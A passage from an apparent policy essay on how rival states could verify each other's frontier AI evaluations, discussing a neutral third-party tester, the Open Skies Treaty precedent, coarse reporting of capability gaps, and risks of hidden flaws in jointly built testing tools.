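If each state tests its own models, its rival has to take the results on trust. If the rival runs the tests, it may learn much more than the scores. A third body could run them and pass on only what both states had agreed to reveal.

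Bucknall and colleagues mention a useful precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance. A third party could similarly blur AI results by reporting only whether the overall gap was more or less than six months. In the example, it would report "more". That is all A needs to know to take every precaution in the race model, and B would not have to reveal its weaknesses field by field. The third party would have to report narrow gaps too, because if it spoke only when the gap was wide, both governments would take its silence to mean that the gap was narrow.

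Finding such a body would be difficult. UK AISI has the skills, but it publishes joint assessments of Chinese models with CAISI, so Beijing would probably not regard it as neutral. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the talks might, over at least one to two years, produce technical evaluation channels between expert bodies in the two countries. It also says that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks.

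The two states could also build the testing tools together, but either might hide a flaw in them that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code for verification tools, which carry the same risk, and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a fault.
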